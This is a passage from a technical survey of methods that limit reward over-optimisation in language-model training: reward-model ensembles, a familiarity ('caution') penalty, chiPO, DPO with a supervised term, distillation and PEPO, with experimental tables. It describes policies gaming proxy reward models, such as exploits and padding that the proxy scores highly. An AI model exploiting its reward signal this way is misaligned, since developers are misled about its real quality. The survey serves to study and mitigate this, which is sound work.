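The cautious rules are no better than the mean at removing an error that all the members share. Suppose all three models in the example overrate A by two more points. A's mean rises to 3.5, its minimum to 2.0 and its variance-penalised mean to 1.92, so A wins under every rule. The variance penalty on A stays the same because adding two points to every score doesn't change their variance.

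Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even among reward models with different pretraining, so Coste and colleagues' ensembles, whose members had the same pretraining, were probably more prone to them. One of Coste and colleagues' prompts asks for the closest airport to Seattle. Each of the three ensemble rules selected an answer that names Seattle-Tacoma, but the answers put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away. At least two of these distances are wrong, yet the ensembles ranked these answers first out of thousands.

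Disagreement between reward models may also be a poor indicator of where they err. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses 2022 work by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement to choose which examples to label next and did no better than choosing at random.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Running several reward models is expensive, and Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that organisations typically train only one for each domain. Their method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. It picks the response with the highest value of

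r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T(x, y) is the vector that one of the reward model's internal layers produces for the prompt and response. P is a smaller network trained on the language model's ordinary responses to predict this vector. P predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so their penalty is large. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this kind of prediction error as a bonus for exploring new situations, which they call "curiosity". Yu and colleagues call theirs "caution" because they use it as a penalty instead.

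They tested it on problems with checkable answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and the OASST reward model scored them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with OASST on GSM8K had also fallen at large n. P learned only from responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (primary-school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
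|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule nearly eliminated the decline and reached a higher peak. But the penalty alone did almost as well there, and better than the combined rule on the other two benchmarks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing familiar responses, and adding scores from a bad reward model can make the results worse.

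The penalty may partly detect format. The instructions asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one problem, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long calculation that halved the wrong quantity and didn't follow the format; the combined rule ranked it 996th. In another problem, the combined rule raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also less than guessing should achieve on its many multiple-choice questions, which suggests that graders couldn't read some of the selected answers.

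The penalty works only if P predicts the vectors neither too poorly nor too well. Larger versions of P predicted the vectors more accurately, but using them led to worse answers being selected, because these versions also predicted the vectors for unfamiliar responses well. The choice of T also affects accuracy. At the best mixture of reward and penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% with vectors from the reward model and 74.9% with vectors from a random network.

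Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with √(log n) in a simplified linear model where the proxy is wrong only about unfamiliar features. Caution cannot correct the proxy's errors on familiar responses, such as a preference for padding that the reference model already produces.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that limits how far the whole distribution of selected responses can move from the reference model. Its accuracy doesn't fall as n grows, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it seldom beats best-of-n at a well-chosen n. Caution can be more selective because it penalises individual responses. Yu and colleagues expect it to work on safety tasks too, but they did not test it on those, on summarisation or on open-ended dialogue, where the most familiar response may be bland.

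### Using the rules to make training data

In distillation, a developer scores the training samples once instead of scoring samples for every query, so using five reward models or a slow similarity calculation is more practical. But a policy trained on the selected responses can repeat their faults on other prompts, so results at selection time may not hold after training.

| Remedy | Tested in training? |
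|---|---|
| Tuning n or the temperature with gold labels | No, only at selection time |
| Closeness to the other samples | Yes, by training with DPO on selected responses |
| Ensembles of reward models | Yes, with PPO, but not by distilling best-of-n |
| Caution | No, only at selection time |

RSO chooses its training pairs by a similar exponential rule, but the RSO paper compared temperatures using win rates measured with the proxy reward model. The comparison therefore does not test whether softening the selection prevents over-optimisation.

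In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, using the minimum or the variance-penalised mean of an ensemble's rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it alone. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward.

Jinnai and colleagues ran the only direct test of a modified best-of-n rule as a source of training data. For each prompt they drew 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They paired the response selected by their closeness rule, as the preferred one, with the response that had the lowest proxy reward, as the rejected one. Averaged over three runs, DPO on these pairs gave a higher gold reward than DPO on pairs whose preferred response came from ordinary best-of-n. Both methods did significantly better than DPO on pairs of random samples. The gold scores came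 from a reward model, and GPT-4o was an additional judge, but no people rated the results.

These experiments used only one round of training. Over repeated rounds, a closeness rule could start to favour the faults it is meant to exclude, because if exploits come to make up most of the policy's samples, they will be close to the average sample and good responses will be outliers. Measuring closeness to the original reference model's samples would avoid this, as would training caution's predictor on those samples and then keeping it fixed, but neither was tried in these experiments.

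## Limiting over-optimisation in preference losses

Developers who have only a fixed set of preference pairs can't label the responses that a policy drifts towards, but they can change the loss so that the policy favours responses whose quality the data support. Researchers call this principle pessimism, which means judging each response by a low but plausible estimate of its reward rather than the best estimate.

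### Pessimism and the two coverage conditions

If labellers compare responses A and B with the same third response, C, the log of each one's odds of beating C estimates how much higher its reward is than C's.

| Response | Comparisons won | Estimated lead | Standard error | Estimate minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −0.06 |
| B | 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

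A has the higher estimate, but that estimate is based on four comparisons. At β = 0.02, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of A over B by about 290,000. A pessimistic rule selects B, which loses about a quarter of a point if A really is better but avoids A if it is bad.

The coverage measure C, the average of π/π_ref over a policy's own responses, indicates how much data each choice needs. For a policy that always gives the same response, C is one divided by that response's probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model wrote the data, and we use each response's share of the data as its probability. A accounts for 4 of the 2,008 responses, so a policy that always gives A has C = 502. B accounts for 1,000, so always giving B has C of about 2.

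Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of pairs needed to match a good policy grows with that policy's C, which is 2 for B. Under an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the largest C of any policy the method might choose, which is at least 502 here. The all-policy guarantee therefore needs about 250 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, even if the developer only needs to match B.

### χ²-regularised preference optimisation

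Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that DPO needs broad coverage because KL divergence is a poor measure of how wrong the proxy may be. Let z now stand for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let ε² again be the proxy's average squared error over the reference model's responses. The policy's average error equals the average of z times the error over reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

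√(average of z²) · √(average squared error) = √(C · ε²)

The χ² divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over reference responses, and C equals one plus twice this divergence. The bound on the error therefore grows with the χ² divergence. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and C = 100. If the response's reference probability is one in a million, the KL divergence only triples, to 13.8 nats, while the bound on the error becomes 100 times as large.

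A penalty of βC limits over-optimisation. The policy's penalised reward can exceed its true reward by at most √C · ε − βC, which is at most ε²/(4β) for any C. The penalty also lowers a good policy's penalised reward by β times that policy's C. The best β balances this reduction against the ε²/(4β) bound, but it depends on the good policy's C, which developers don't know. If they set β without knowing it, the guaranteed error bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

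To turn this into a preference loss, Huang and colleagues use the sum of the χ² and KL penalties. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives β(z + log z) plus a constant. Their loss, χPO, therefore replaces log z in DPO with z + log z:

−log σ(β[z_w + log z_w] − β[z_l + log z_l])

They also clip the gap inside σ to a fixed range. The KL penalty is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can make a response's probability exactly zero, and the rearrangement then fails. *SquareχPO* (2025), which adapts the method to private and corrupted labels, likewise attributes the pessimism to the added linear term.

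The table shows the reward lead, at β = 0.1, that a response needs over one whose probability stays the same.

| z | log z | z + log z | Lead needed with log z | Lead needed with z + log z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 12.30 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 104.61 | 0.46 | 10.36 |

With the logarithm, an error of half a point can make a response 100 times as likely, while with the χ² link this takes an error of more than ten points. The two links nearly agree for small z, so χPO can still suppress bad responses.

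Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are exploits that the proxy scores one point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the exact solution gives exploits 99.6% of the probability under the KL penalty and 8.7% under the mixed penalty. If those responses really were one point better, the KL penalty would produce the better policy.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rates are averages over three runs.

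| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the usual setting for DPO, where the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. In the other rows, χPO declines much less than DPO, and at β = 0.005 DPO collapses while χPO does not.

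The experiments only partly test the loss in the theory. Large ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used z^α + γ·log z and searched over two values each of α and γ. Five of the six χPO results appear to use α = ¼. At z = 100, z^¼ is only 3.2. With γ = 0.1, the setting in four of those five results, the penalty at that ratio is weaker than DPO's log z and overtakes it only when z reaches several thousand. Ratios for whole summaries can easily be that large, so the method may still work as intended, but its link grows much more slowly than z + log z.

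χPO costs about as much computation as DPO. Its guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Without the second assumption, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with single-policy coverage alone.

### DPO with a supervised term

A simpler change is to add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, a different team from the one behind RSO, derive this loss from a game. The policy seeks a high reward, while an opponent looks for a reward model that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to some baseline responses. The derivation has three steps:

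1. For a fixed reward model r, the policy's best achievable reward, less the KL penalty, is β · log Z(x).
2. Subtract the baseline's average reward. Since r equals β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z(x), the Z terms cancel and leave the average of −β · log(π/π_ref) over the baseline responses.
3. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so this is the supervised loss on the baseline responses, multiplied by β.

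With the preferred responses as the baseline, the full loss is

DPO loss + η · β · [−log π(y_w|x)]

where η sets the opponent's strength. In DPO, β changes only the size of the update on a pair, while the supervised term also changes its direction, and so counteracts the fall in the preferred response's probability.

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with η = 0.005 and otherwise the same settings as for DPO. GPT-4 judged all three evaluations.

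| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with supervised term | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench (multi-turn questions, out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons, the new models beat the DPO models 56% and 54% of the time. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. The models trained with the supervised term did better on every measure, but the gains are small, and the experiment did not vary β or the length of training to test whether the term delays a decline. The preferred responses kept higher probabilities than under DPO, but this is weak evidence of better output, since Shi and colleagues found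 that a moderate fall in these probabilities often accompanies better scores.

The supervised term adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates these probabilities. Its guarantee requires the data to cover both the baseline and the good policy. It also requires the set of possible reward models to be convex, which roughly means that blending any two models in the set gives another model in the set. Without convexity, the derivation may not solve the original game, because the policy moves before the opponent in that game but after it in the derivation.

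Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues built a counterexample with two candidate policies. Both fit the comparisons equally well and give the responses in the data the same probability, so the supervised term is the same for both, even though one favours a worthless response. A real network is not restricted to two policies and could raise the probability of the observed responses instead. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that the term usually fails.

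### Training on reward-model scores

DPO can push the gap between two responses towards infinity because a single label gives it no finite target. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* supplies one by first training a separate reward model r, then fitting the policy's implicit rewards to its scores:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β · log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])²

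IPO is the special case of distillation where the target reward difference is always one point. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratio gap in IPO is 10 nats for every pair, while in distillation it is 3 nats if the reward model scores one response 0.3 points higher than the other and 20 nats if it scores it 2 points higher. The pairs need no human labels, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

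The loss has the same solution as the KL-penalised objective if the pairs cover every possible response. Real pairs do not, so the paper adds a pessimistic version with several reward models. This version maximises the policy's advantage over the reference model, as measured by whichever reward model rates that advantage lowest. In theory, the solution is the policy with the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), among those that exactly fit a reward model in the set. In practice, the researchers fit the policy to the closest reward model in each batch and add a penalty on the forward divergence. They also add this penalty to plain DPO.

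The forward divergence is, up to a constant, a supervised loss on the reference model's responses, so it differs from Liu and colleagues' term mainly in which responses the policy imitates. This choice matters in the earlier example, where responses 1 and 2 have conflicting labels and response 3 has none.

| Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | DPO or χPO loss | Supervised term on preferred responses | Forward KL divergence |
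|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | infinite |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 1.39 | 13.82 | 3.51 |

Both added terms rule out the last policy. The supervised term takes probability away from the unjudged response, while the forward divergence keeps it at its original probability. The χPO loss can't distinguish the three policies because it, too, depends only on differences within pairs. Its link function limits how much probability an overestimated response gains, but adds no information about how the unjudged response compares with the others.

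To test distillation, the researchers relabelled the Reddit summary pairs with an oracle reward model, which also served as the gold measure. They selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, for both summaries and helpful dialogues. It did significantly better on biased data, particularly in its pessimistic form.

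The researchers knew that the bias concerned length, so they trained five reward models on subsets where the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. Developers may not know which feature is misleading, in which case all five models might share the same bias. The extra work is training the reward models and scoring the pairs once, after which policy training is much like DPO.

### PEPO: sampling where several policies agree

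Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to an ensemble of policies. Their method, PEPO, divides the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each. It corrects the policies' probabilities so that their implicit rewards share a common zero, then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest corrected probability. The following example shows how two policies might combine if we ignore the correction.

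| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 55% | 30% | 67% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 22% |

Policy 1's high probability for A has little effect because policy 2 gives A a lower probability. To sample from the last column, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. Here it accepts 45% of draws. The policies' distributions may overlap very little for long answers, so the main experiments approximate this method by taking the minimum one token at a time.

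Each policy's loss also includes a small head start for the preferred response, so the policy learns a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In the theoretical version, the head start has the same effect as adding two losses to a response's record. In the opening example, A's 3 wins out of 4 become 3 out of 6, and its estimated lead drops from 1.10 to 0, while B's lead stays at 0.84.

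Training the policies on disjoint subsets makes their errors more independent, so the policies are less likely to overrate the same response, but each learns from less data. In theory, the number of policies, L, should be the smallest that ensures pessimism. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives L = 32. In simulations of that size, L = 3 worked best, and two or three policies were enough for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models. The practical method uses far fewer policies than its guarantee requires. The guarantee also covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses and no weights shared among them.

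In return, PEPO doesn't need to know which model wrote the data. The language models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. χPO's ratio to the reference model is then a poor guide to how much data supports a response. Barla and colleagues constructed a case where the best of three responses makes up 93% of the data but has a reference probability of 0.025%. Its true C is about 1.1, but χPO treats it as 4,000 and avoids the response, while PEPO finds it.

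They also compared the methods' win rates over the initial models on AlpacaEval 2.0, using each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. This is an outside test of χPO and the supervised term, but not of PEPO. χPO did clearly better than the supervised term on Mistral and about equally well on Llama, although neither method's guarantee applies to these data.

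PEPO's policies share a frozen base model, and each adds trainable weights equal to only about 0.5 to 1.5% of the base model's, so an ensemble takes little extra memory. Generation is slower because every policy must score every token. In a test on Llama, sampling whole responses gave the highest win rate but took the longest, even with a milder rule than taking the minimum. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers can't easily use it before a further stage of training.

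### Would a well-tuned β or early stopping do as well?

A developer might prefer to keep DPO and tune it. The χPO experiment gives some support for this, since DPO did about as well as χPO with β = 0.05 and one pass through the data. χPO's clear advantage in the experiment was that it tolerated bad settings.

Tuning β has a limit, however, because one value has to suit every prompt. A simplified version of Huang and colleagues' counterexample has two prompts. On the first, half of the reference model's responses are 0.05 points better than the rest, and the proxy reflects this difference. On the second, half are worth 0.5 points and the rest are worth nothing, including one response in 2,000 that never appears in the data and that the proxy scores at 1. The table gives the probability of the better responses under the exact solutions.

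| Penalty and β | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.14 | 59% | 94% |
| KL, β = 0.01 | 99% | practically 0% |
| χ² and KL, β = 0.01 | 96% | 98% |

The first row shows the best compromise for the KL penalty. With a smaller β, the model learns the fine distinction but also follows the proxy's error. With the mixed penalty, it does well on both prompts. The example is deliberately unfavourable to DPO, and it is unknown how often real prompts conflict like this.

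Neither evaluation loss nor accuracy on held-out pairs is a reliable signal for early stopping. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained DPO variants that learn which of two preferences is stronger. On UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one variant was about eight points more accurate than the nearest baseline, but another variant wrote better responses.

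Developers can instead have a judge compare responses from several checkpoints, which is a much stronger alternative to the new losses. PEPO still beat χPO and the supervised term when each was evaluated at its best epoch. A fair test of plain DPO would tune β and choose checkpoints by win rate, with as many trials as the new loss gets. The χPO comparison searched extra settings only for χPO, and Liu and colleagues kept β fixed, so neither met this standard.
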